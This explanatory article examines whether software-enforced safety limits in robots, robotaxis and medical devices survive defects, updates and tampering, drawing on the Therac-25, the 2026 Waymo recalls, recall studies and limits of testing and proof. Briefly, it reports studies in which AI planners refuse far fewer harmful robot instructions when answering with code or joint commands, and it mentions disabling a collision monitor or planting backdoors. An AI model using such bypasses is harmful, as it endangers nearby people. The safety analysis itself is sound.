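# Do Software-Enforced Safety Constraints Survive Defects, Tampering and Updates in AI-Connected Devices?

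## What is a software-enforced safety constraint, and what would it take for one to persist?

A safety constraint is a rule about what a device must always or never do to avoid harm. A lift must not move while its doors are open, and a robot arm must stop when someone opens the gate of its cage. Engineers can enforce such a rule with a physical part that makes the harmful action impossible, such as a steel stop that blocks an arm from swinging too far. They can also enforce it with code or a trained AI model, which makes the constraint software-enforced. Such a constraint works only while the software runs, receives correct information and can overrule other commands to the motors.

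Robots, cars, drones, aircraft and medical devices rely on software-enforced safety constraints. Many are now AI-connected devices, meaning physical devices whose behaviour depends on an AI model, on board or accessed over a network. Their manufacturers keep changing the software for years after the sale, so a limit that held at release may no longer hold five years later.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method, treats safety as a control problem. A controller sends commands to a physical process, receives feedback and enforces constraints on what the process may do, such as keeping cars a minimum distance apart or keeping the pressure in a deep-water well below a safe level. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives templates for writing such constraints. One template states the condition under which a controller must give a command, and another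 states the condition under which it must not. Two more set deadlines for starting or stopping the command.

Software can test the condition in such a rule only through sensors, whose readings may not match actual conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air. Software blocks them until signals such as weight on the wheels and wheel spin indicate a landing. When one aircraft landed on a very wet runway, its wheels hydroplaned and the signals did not appear. The pilots could not engage the reversers, so the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. No component had failed, and the software had enforced the constraint as designed.

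### Common kinds

An interlock keeps a machine from operating until a required condition is met. Radiation machines that deliver both electrons and X-rays need one because X-ray mode uses a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron mode and is safe only with a filter in the beam's path. The filter sits on a turntable, and manufacturers traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to confirm the turntable's position before treatment (Leveson, *Medical Devices*).

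A drone's software enforces no-fly boundaries by comparing the drone's satellite position with a stored map of forbidden areas. It blocks take-off inside those areas and stops the drone at their edges. Flight-envelope protection on an airliner similarly limits speed, bank and the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. Computers between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces cut back any command that would take the aircraft past its safe limits.

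Some industrial robots slow down or stop as people come closer. ISO 10218-1, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots, covers this function under the name "speed and separation monitoring" (ISO, 2025).

Developers train an AI model on examples until it usually refuses harmful or impossible requests, so no line of code contains the rule. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* reports that this model, which plans tasks for robots, became better at refusing plans that break physical limits such as a robot's payload capacity. However, models can refuse far less often when their output controls a robot than when they answer in conversation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites simulation tests by Sun and colleagues in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions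 made as text requests. The rate fell to 25% when the models answered by writing a robot program, and to 18–19% when they commanded the arm's position or joints directly.

### One speed limit in five layers

A hypothetical delivery robot can drive on pavements at up to 3 m/s but may not exceed 1.5 m/s within 3 metres of a person. In Thomas's form, the controller shall not command more than 1.5 m/s when a person is within 3 metres. Engineers could place that rule in any of five layers, and each layer needs different information to apply it.

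The top level is a planner, a language model that turns a request such as "take this parcel to number 14" into steps and calls other programs to carry them out. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google model that works this way, with navigation software as one of its possible tools. They report that it halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. To obey the delivery robot's limit, a planner needs to be given the rule, through training or instructions, and to have a view of the street recent enough to act on. Timing is a difficulty because the model's reported average error in locating an event in a video is 0.96 seconds, and the delivery robot covers almost 3 metres in that time at full speed.

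Tests of physical safety reasoning support the same conclusion. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that small models, and models with less computing time per answer, typically did worse. It describes the remaining gaps as ones to close before AI systems can meet standards such as IEC 61508, which grade how reliable a safety function must be. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's published description of the newer model, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work. Google also uses safety measures outside the planner. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes combining AI safety methods with traditional physical measures, and the design in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) includes low-level subsystems for collision avoidance.

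Below the planner, navigation code chooses a path and a speed. It needs a map, the robot's position on it and the places where limits apply. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, lets operators draw speed limits into the map. They can set each limit as a percentage of the robot's top speed or as an absolute value, as its developers explain in *Speed Restriction Support Now Available*. The choice matters when robots in a fleet have different top speeds, because a 50% limit means 1.5 m/s for a robot that can reach 3 m/s and 2 m/s for one that can reach 4 m/s. The navigation code also needs live detections of people, because a map can mark a school entrance in advance but not a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

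A speed check is a small separate program between the navigation code and the motors. Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, for example, reads the sensors directly and passes each speed command through unchanged unless something enters a zone around the robot, in which case it slows or stops the robot. In the "limit" mode described in *Collision Monitor Node*, the program caps the speed once enough sensor points, four by default, fall inside the zone. It does not have to recognise people, so it will also slow the robot for a lamp post, which delays the robot but is the safer error.

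The speed check does need a zone of the right size. If the robot travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a, it must begin to slow when a standing person is still this many metres away:

d = 3 + v·t + (v² − 1.5²) / 2a

With v = 3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², the distance is 3 + 0.9 + 2.25 = 6.15 metres. It grows if the person is walking towards the robot. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the British edition of the companion standard for complete robot installations, has a mandatory annex on separation distance. The check also needs recent sensor data. By default, Nav2 stops the robot when a sensor has delivered nothing for two seconds, and the delivery robot could travel 6 metres in that time. Nav2's developers also point out that the program runs on an ordinary processor, so it offers no hard real-time safety certification, which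 would guarantee that it always responds in time.

Firmware is low-level software, stored in a device, that runs its hardware. In the motor controller, it measures how fast the wheels turn and adjusts the power. Many industrial drives offer a function called safely limited speed. SEW-Eurodrive's *SLS* defines it as preventing the drive from exceeding a set speed, with a fault response, usually a controlled stop, if it does. The firmware needs the wheel size to convert a road speed into a rotation speed. For wheels 20 centimetres across, 1.5 m/s is about 143 revolutions per minute. If a technician fits 25-centimetre wheels and doesn't update the wheel-size setting, the robot travels at almost 1.9 m/s at the same rotation speed. Dold's *Safe Limited Speed (SLS)* calls for protection that lets only the machine's manufacturer change the limit values, and for an acceptance test after every change.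 Motor firmware has no camera, so some higher layer must still signal that a person is near.

The last layer is an electrical limiter, a circuit that caps the voltage to the motors and so the robot's top speed on level ground. It needs no information and runs no code, so it is the only one of the five layers that is not software-enforced. A hardware circuit can protect people from mistakes in every program above it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes one that halts a radiation beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. On the delivery robot, though, a fixed cap of 1.5 m/s would also apply on empty pavements, doubling the time the robot takes over every clear stretch.

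The layers that best detect whether a person is near are therefore the hardest to certify, while the simplest and most dependable layer cannot detect people at all. A designer who wants both speed and safety has to connect these layers, and each connection adds a possible point of failure.

### Why limits moved into software

Cost is one reason to enforce safety in software. Adding a check to the code of a device that already has a processor adds almost nothing to the price of each unit, whereas a hardware interlock needs parts, wiring and maintenance. The maker of the Therac-25 radiation machine relied on the computer's monitoring and chose not to duplicate all the existing hardware protections. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, finds the same substitution in aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons systems, and adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. She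 attributes part of the trend to a widespread belief that software does not fail.

Software is also easier to adapt. BSI notes that the risks of a robot installation vary with its programs, use and maintenance. One robot model may therefore need different limits in different buildings. An engineer can change a number in a settings file in minutes, but replacing a mechanical stop would take far longer.

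The third reason, which would hold even if hardware were free, is that a limit that applies only near people depends on perception, and a steel stop cannot detect a pedestrian. ISO's robot standard now covers mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic ways of limiting a robot's motion. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. However, the standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not cover a delivery robot on a pavement.

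### Persistence and how a constraint is lost

A constraint persists if it holds in every software version that a device runs in service, under the conditions the constraint was written for. A fleet may run several versions at once, and the constraint must hold in all of them. The definition includes conditions because, as Leveson argues, the safety of software depends on the system around it. If a robot keeps to a speed limit written for dry pavements but slides on ice, the limit has still persisted, although its designers may have chosen the conditions badly.

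Small risks add up under this strict definition. If each of 20 updates carried an independent 1% chance of breaking the limit, the chance of the limit surviving all of them would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 0.1% per update, it would be 98%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they don't account for repair. A fault that the manufacturer corrects within a day breaks persistence just as one that lasts three years does, but it exposes far fewer people.

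Persistence also depends on parts of the system outside the code that contains the limit. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, including parts nobody has proved correct. For the delivery robot's speed check, it includes the sensors, the file that sets the zone, the operating system, the motor firmware, and the manufacturer's systems for approving and sending out new software. A constraint can be lost through any of these, in four ways.

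A constraint may never have worked because of a defect, which is a mistake in code, design or requirements, whether or not it has caused harm yet. The delivery robot's designers might have mounted its scanner so high that the beam passes over small children, and the mistake could go unnoticed until a child steps in front of the robot. Leveson attributes nearly all accidents involving software to flawed requirements of this sort, where the program meets its specification but the specification is wrong.

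A software change may break the constraint by introducing a regression, a fault in something that worked before. Manufacturers now send much of their new software as over-the-air (OTA) updates, which a device receives over a network and installs without a workshop visit. Suppose an update raises the delivery robot's top speed to 4 m/s. By the formula above, it must now begin to slow 8.8 metres from a person, but the zone still ends at 6.15 metres. The 1.5 m/s limit is still in the code, but the robot now exceeds it near people. Settings can also change their meaning between versions. In an older release of Nav2's monitor, the threshold was the largest number of sensor points that would not trigger a zone, while in newer releases it is the smallest number that will.

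Someone may bypass a safety constraint, which can take little skill. Nav2's monitor has an on/off switch, and setting its sensor timeout to zero disables the stop for missing data, so an operator annoyed by needless halts could remove the protection in a minute. An attacker may instead use a vulnerability, which is a defect that gives an attacker a way in, or a backdoor, which is a hidden function or trigger planted to gain control or change behaviour. To defend against altered software, manufacturers commonly use code signing. They attach a cryptographic signature to each approved version, and the device checks the signature before it installs or runs the code. A valid signature shows who approved the software, but not whether the speed limit inside still works.

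Finally, an authorised party may remove the constraint. The delivery company might decide that 1.5 m/s is too slow and have the manufacturer send a properly signed update that raises the limit to 2.5 m/s, much as a drone maker can turn a no-fly boundary into a warning. Neither testing nor security will prevent this, because no part has malfunctioned and nobody has broken in. A rule about who may make the decision, and on what evidence, can prevent it. For example, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for motor drives (IEC, 2016) calls for a formal request, an impact analysis, authorisation and documentation when a modification is made.

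## How do defects already in the code defeat a safety constraint?

A defect can remain in a device's code for years before conditions expose it. The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that relied on software for much of its safety. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of these machines in the United States and Canada, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner link three of the accidents to two faults in the code. They could not determine which errors caused the other three.

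The constraint was never to fire the beam at X-ray strength unless the turntable had moved the X-ray filter into the beam's path. Each fault broke this constraint in a different way.

### A correction that the machine missed

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations of the accident produced doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later. On 11 April, the same sequence of keys led to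 an overdose in a second patient, who died within three weeks.

The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when programs running at the same time act in a certain order. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from AECL's description. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the keyboard program set a flag to show that data entry was complete. The data-entry routine then read the chosen mode, loaded the matching beam settings and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.

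During those seconds, a delay routine was supposed to check for edits. It did so only while another flag showed that the magnets were being set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. The routine ran several times because the machine had several magnets, but it did not detect edits made after the first run. If an operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within 8 seconds, the display showed the new mode but the beam settings did not change.

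Meanwhile, a separate program read the new mode and moved the turntable to match it, so the turntable was in position for electrons but the beam was set for X-rays. The software appears not to have checked whether the two matched.

The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years before the first accident, and the operator had become faster with practice. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after that accident but could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it with the operator's help, once he had practised typing the sequence quickly enough.

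### A counter that returned to zero

The other fault injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. Operators used a light to line up the patient while the turntable was in a third position, which had no X-ray filter. The software was supposed to block the beam until the turntable left that position.

While the machine was being prepared, a test routine ran several hundred times, and each pass added one to a variable named Class3. The program checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. Class3 was stored in a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255. Leveson and Turner explain that it therefore returned to 0 on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of these passes, and the machine fired its full beam with the turntable in the wrong place. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead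 of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April of complications related to the overdose.

If the button press falls on a random pass, the chance of hitting the fault is 1 in 256. A tester who repeated the sequence 50 times would have about an 82% chance, or (255/256)⁵⁰, of never seeing it. AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass, so it could no longer overflow.

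### Why the Therac-20 injured nobody

AECL reused routines from an older machine, the Therac-20, in part of the Therac-25's software, and the fast-editing fault was in both. A Therac-20 used for teaching at the University of Chicago had been blowing fuses and tripping breakers ever since it arrived. Frank Borger, the physicist there, noticed that this happened when a new class of students started, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped for months. New students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Leveson and Turner recount that after the Tyler accidents, Borger experimented with editing sequences and found that the same fault was responsible.

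The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on when the settings did not match. Its computer only added convenience to a machine that could run safely without it. AECL reused the code in the Therac-25 but left out some of the hardware that had made the code's mistakes harmless. Years of injury-free treatment on the Therac-20 were therefore no evidence that its software was sound.

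AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 could not reveal the problem because it left out remaining programming errors, on the assumption that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch, modified the machines and announced that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. The Yakima clinic received the modification in September, and a patient there suffered an overdose in December. The staff at first attributed it to an unknown cause, partly because they trusted the improvement AECL had announced.

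By February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of two further software faults that could expose patients to unnecessary radiation and had concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. AECL agreed to add hardware protection as well as new code. We can't tell from this one case how often defects defeat safety constraints. A single programmer had developed the software with very little documentation, and AECL had done minimal testing of its individual parts. Leveson and Turner nevertheless considered such mistakes fairly common in safety-critical systems of the time.

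### Robotaxis in closed lanes

In June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, recalled the cars in its fleet that could use freeways without a driver. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars don't have to be brought in for repair, since Waymo owns them all and can send them new software. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and lists the share with the defect as 100%, as expected, since every car runs the same driving system.

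On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of known closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo attributes this to the system "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both.

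A hypothetical planner shows how the two causes can combine. Suppose it gives each possible path a penalty and takes the path with the lowest total. Entering a closed lane costs C points, staying in the present lane near some other hazard costs H points, and the car's perception software puts the probability that the neighbouring lane is closed at p. The planner changes lanes whenever

p · C < H

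With C = 100 and H = 30, the car enters the lane if p is below 0.3. Better perception would help by raising p when the cones mark a real closure. Raising C to 300 would also help, because the car would then enter only if p was below 0.1. But the car would also stay beside the other hazard more often when stray cones meant nothing.

Engineers could avoid this trade by making closed lanes absolutely forbidden. But the car must also avoid hitting the vehicle in front, and it should not stop in a live freeway lane. If all three rules were absolute, a blocked road could leave the car with no permitted move. Someone therefore has to rank the rules in advance, and a bad ranking can make the car violate a constraint even when the code works as intended.

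Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher against other hazards and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be inside one. The repair was fast. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area events, which removed most of the danger. It began sending out the new software on 16 June, and all of its driverless cars had it by 29 June, within six weeks of the events.

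The repair did not solve the problem. Three Waymo cars later entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited recurring incursions despite corrective action, while Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and no car crashed. The company paused freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two new recalls that month, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. The constraint had not persisted, whether because the old defect survived the repair or because a different one had the same effect.

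### Water that the car detected

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a separate recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles. It reports one incident, on 20 April 2026, in which a car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

The system perceived the water but lacked a firm enough rule about what to do next. Either nobody had required it to stop for deep water on a fast road, or some other goal outweighed stopping. The second possibility fits the fact that the defect concerns only higher-speed roads, where a stationary car is itself a hazard. Waymo left the cause field in its filing blank, so this explanation is a guess.

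On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to its maps. This interim remedy protects passengers by keeping cars away from likely floods, but it depends on good forecasts and maps and does not teach the driving system to stop. In November, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* that several cars had caused traffic jams during a storm and that Waymo had paused its service in the city.

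The Therac-25 and Waymo cases contain four kinds of defect, and a repair for one may do nothing for another. The overflow of Class3 was a coding error that made the program sometimes skip a check the design called for. A programmer can correct such an error in one line. The missing comparison between turntable and beam settings was a missing requirement, which careful coding would not have supplied. In Phoenix, the cars had a rule about closed roads but did not recognise the signs, a perception failure that calls for better sensing or training data. Ranking other hazards above a construction zone is a conflict between two rules, and engineers have to decide which takes priority.

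### How many defects remain, and how many matter

Engineers measure defect density in defects per thousand lines of code. The figure for software in service is always an estimate, since nobody can count the defects that nobody has found. Take a hypothetical vehicle with 10 million lines of code and half a defect left in every thousand lines:

10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 remaining defects

At a tenth of that density, 500 would remain. Most of these defects could never break a safety constraint. Much of a vehicle's code runs displays, entertainment, diagnostics and record-keeping. Other defects sit in code that rarely runs, or produce a wrong value that a later check rejects. A defect becomes dangerous only if it can affect a constraint, something triggers it, and the trigger coincides with a hazard such as a person in the road. If one defect in a thousand could affect a constraint, the hypothetical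 vehicle would have five such defects among its 5,000.

Those five may be hard to locate, because a defect in code that seems unrelated to safety can still affect it. The Tyler fault was in how the software handled the cursor on a data-entry screen, but it affected the beam because the screen and the beam controls shared variables. The Therac-25's computer had only 32K of memory, yet by early 1987 the FDA had a list of at least four software faults that could harm patients. A small program that directly controls a dangerous process can contain more dangerous defects than a much larger one that mostly draws maps.

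A larger fleet also encounters rare defects more often. If a defect appears once in a million lane changes, a person who makes 100 lane changes a day would encounter it about once in 27 years. A fleet of 3,871 cars, each making as many lane changes, would encounter it every two to three days. Failures may cluster, since identical software tends to make the same mistake in the same place. Twelve of the 13 construction-zone events in the June recall happened on two days. Attackers can also trigger a rare defect on purpose.

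### What recalls can and cannot measure

The best population figures are for medical devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. Those 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events, with each pairing of a recall number and a device counted as one event.

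Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices that reached the market by the same route. This suggests that many of the problems were present from the start. The team estimated that 91.8% of devices would get through their first five years without a recall. But 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

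A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a lower figure. Of 903 devices authorised between August 1995 and August 2024, 43 (4.8%) had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. The two studies used different cut-off dates and methods, so the gap is not evidence of improvement. They also differ in how strongly they link recalls to thin evidence before release. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In the newer study, missing information about clinical studies was associated with a 39% higher hazard of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about 250% higher.

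Neither percentage measures how often AI fails. Many of these devices contain pumps, scanners or other hardware, and a measurement error can come from a sensor as well as from a model. A recall may also involve a fault that did not affect any safety constraint.

Software's share of vehicle recalls also depends on how it is defined. Waymo listed "Software" as the type of remedy for the construction-zone recall but left that field blank for the flood recall, where the interim remedy was a set of restrictions and new maps. A count based on remedies would therefore miss the flood recall, although a driving system's behaviour caused both. NHTSA (2026) classified the flood recall under the vehicle's electrical system. Counting by remedy could also include a mechanical fault that a manufacturer handled by reprogramming the car to put less strain on a weak part. The share also changes depending on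 whether an analyst counts recalls or vehicles, since a recall of 3,871 robotaxis is one recall, just like a recall of a million family cars, but involves far fewer vehicles.

These figures leave out failures that nobody recognised. The Chicago machine blew fuses for years before Borger connected the blown fuses with a software fault, and the Yakima staff recognised their first overdose only after a second patient was hurt about a year later. Lee and colleagues note that their study excludes software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so repairs made that way are missing too.

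Recall counts also don't show how often devices met the conditions in which they could fail. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* At that rate, the 13 construction-zone events between 11 April and 18 May amount to about one in every 200,000 trips. But most trips never come near roadworks on a freeway. The number of events per closure encountered would be more useful, and it could be far higher. Without it, nobody can tell from the recalls alone whether the June update made the cars much safer around construction zones or hardly changed them.

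A rising number of recalls can mean worse software, more devices in use or more diligent reporting. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes the June recall as the sixth in a series, but that count could also reflect how closely Waymo can monitor its own fleet. Its safety board decided on a recall four days after a single empty car drove into water. If a privately owned car did the same without being damaged, its manufacturer might never find out.

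## Can testing or proof show that a constraint holds?

A manufacturer can check whether a constraint holds before an accident happens, either by running the device and counting failures or by proving mathematically that the software obeys the constraint. Testing exercises the whole device, including parts that nobody fully understands, but only in the situations that arise during the tests. A proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, though it applies only to the parts of the device that someone has described mathematically.

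### What failure-free driving shows

Suppose a fleet drives for n hours without breaking a constraint. If failures come at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is

e^(−λn)

The probability of seeing no failures falls to 5% when λn is about 3. Any failure rate above 3/n would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure, so a test without failures supports, at 95% confidence, a rate below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

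A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each driving 20 hours a day, accumulates 60,000 hours a day. Supporting a claim of less than one failure per million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours, which the fleet completes in 50 days. Supporting a claim of less than one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours, or about 137 years. A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, which extends the 50 days to 79.

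The easier target, one failure per million hours, may not be good enough, because this fleet would still break the constraint about 22 times a year. At one failure per billion hours, the fleet would break it about once in 46 years.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), with systems such as flight controls in mind. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

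Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the testing, such as tracking how reliability improves as engineers remove bugs and extrapolating from the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

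Another approach is for separate teams to write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This works best if the versions fail independently, but programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable software, testing can't show that failures are independent. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But even if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures.

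Growth in computing power since 1993 has shortened some of these test times. If 10,000 simulated vehicles ran around the clock at ten times real time, they would cover 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. But the result would apply to the simulated world, which contains only the hazards its designers thought to include. A simulator without deep floodwater would not have exposed the Waymo defect of April 2026.

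Many claims also need far less evidence than a claim of one failure per billion hours. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) puts an average human driver's rate of fatal failures at about one per 100 million miles. If the 3,000 vehicles average 15 miles an hour, they need about 333 days without a fatal failure to support a claim that their rate is no higher. A fleet operator can therefore test whether its cars roughly match human drivers, but not whether they are a hundred times safer.

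The rule of three also assumes that each hour is an independent trial. A fleet that spends a dry summer on the same streets gathers less evidence than it would from the same mileage in varied conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that doubt about independence can eventually lower an assessor's confidence even as the number of failure-free tests grows. This can happen because a very long run without failures is also what one would expect if the tests were nearly identical.

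### What a new release does to old evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the version of the software that the claim is about. If the fleet of 3,000 receives a release every six weeks, it drives about 2.5 million hours on each version. Even with no failures, the operator could never use the current version's record alone to support a claim of fewer than about 1.2 failures per million hours.

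When an update changes only the colour of a menu, discarding the evidence from earlier versions seems wasteful. To keep that evidence, someone has to argue that the update has not made the constraint less reliable, and say how sure they are. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this for a new version of a self-driving car, or for the same car in a new place, using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Many probability distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

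*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and wants to claim that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the method gives 84.4% confidence in that claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. The benefit levels off as winter scenarios accumulate.

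In that example the season changes while the software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related methods that carry evidence across changes to the vehicle, again assuming that the change was an improvement. That is a strong assumption for a software update, which may have introduced a regression. Someone who already believes the update did no harm can use these methods to calculate how much weight to give the old evidence, but the reasons for that belief have to come from elsewhere.

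One possible reason is that the update did not change the relevant part. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, might keep the overall failure rate steady while the learned driving software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because new driving software makes different mistakes for the subsystem to catch. The argument is weaker still for a retrained model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes carrying evidence from one version of a machine-learning component to the next as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain such a model's workings well enough to identify what has stayed the same.

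The manufacturer also has to know which evidence depends on which component. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which discusses robots that revise their own learning procedures, recommends recording the component versions behind every safety check and marking the check as stale when any of them changes. It gives the example of an update that rescales the numbers a robot uses for its movements. Similarly, if a delivery robot's speed limit is set as a percentage of its top speed and an update raises that top speed, the old test result no longer shows that the robot stays within 1.5 m/s, even though the checked line of code is unchanged.

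### Why no tool can check every program

Testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, so NASA's formal methods researchers concluded that life-critical systems need the most rigorous development methods available, meaning mathematical ones. The strongest of these is formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program is supposed to do.

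Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. A manufacturer therefore cannot have a universal checker for whether programs obey a given constraint.

The proof starts from a problem that Alan Turing had already shown to be unsolvable, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. (If a tool could decide this, a programmer could write a program that asks the tool about itself and then does the opposite of the answer.) Now suppose that a checker could always tell whether a robot's software will ever break the 1.5 m/s limit:

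1. Take any program Q, which need not have anything to do with robots.
2. Write robot software that first runs Q with the motors off and then, if Q finishes, drives at 3 m/s towards the nearest person.
3. This software breaks the limit exactly when Q finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the robot software would therefore reveal whether Q finishes. Since this would work for every Q, the checker would solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist.

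Strictly, the theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real device has a finite number of states, and a tool could in principle check them all. But 32 kilobytes of memory alone can be in 2^262,144 different states, which is too many to check one by one in practice.

The theorem still allows a proof that one particular program is correct. Tools can also return "don't know" when they cannot settle a case, and engineers can write code that is easy to analyse, for example by giving every loop a fixed maximum number of steps.

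When the delivery robot's zone is occupied, its speed check outputs the smaller of the requested speed and 1.5 m/s. An engineer can prove that the output then never exceeds 1.5 m/s by considering only two cases. If the request is above 1.5 m/s, the output is 1.5 m/s. Otherwise, the output is the request, which is at most 1.5 m/s. These cases cover every possible request, including ones that no tester would think to try.

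The proof also covers a request of −3 m/s, which is full speed in reverse. Because −3 is less than 1.5, the program passes the request on, and the robot can back into someone at 3 m/s without breaking the rule that the engineer proved. The specification should have limited the speed in both directions.

### What seL4 proves, and what it cost

The landmark example of a proved program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and hardware each program may use. *seL4*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler (code written in a processor's own instructions). Its developers proved that the C code does what an abstract specification requires in every case. This rules out whole classes of common mistakes, such as buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end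 of the memory set aside for it.

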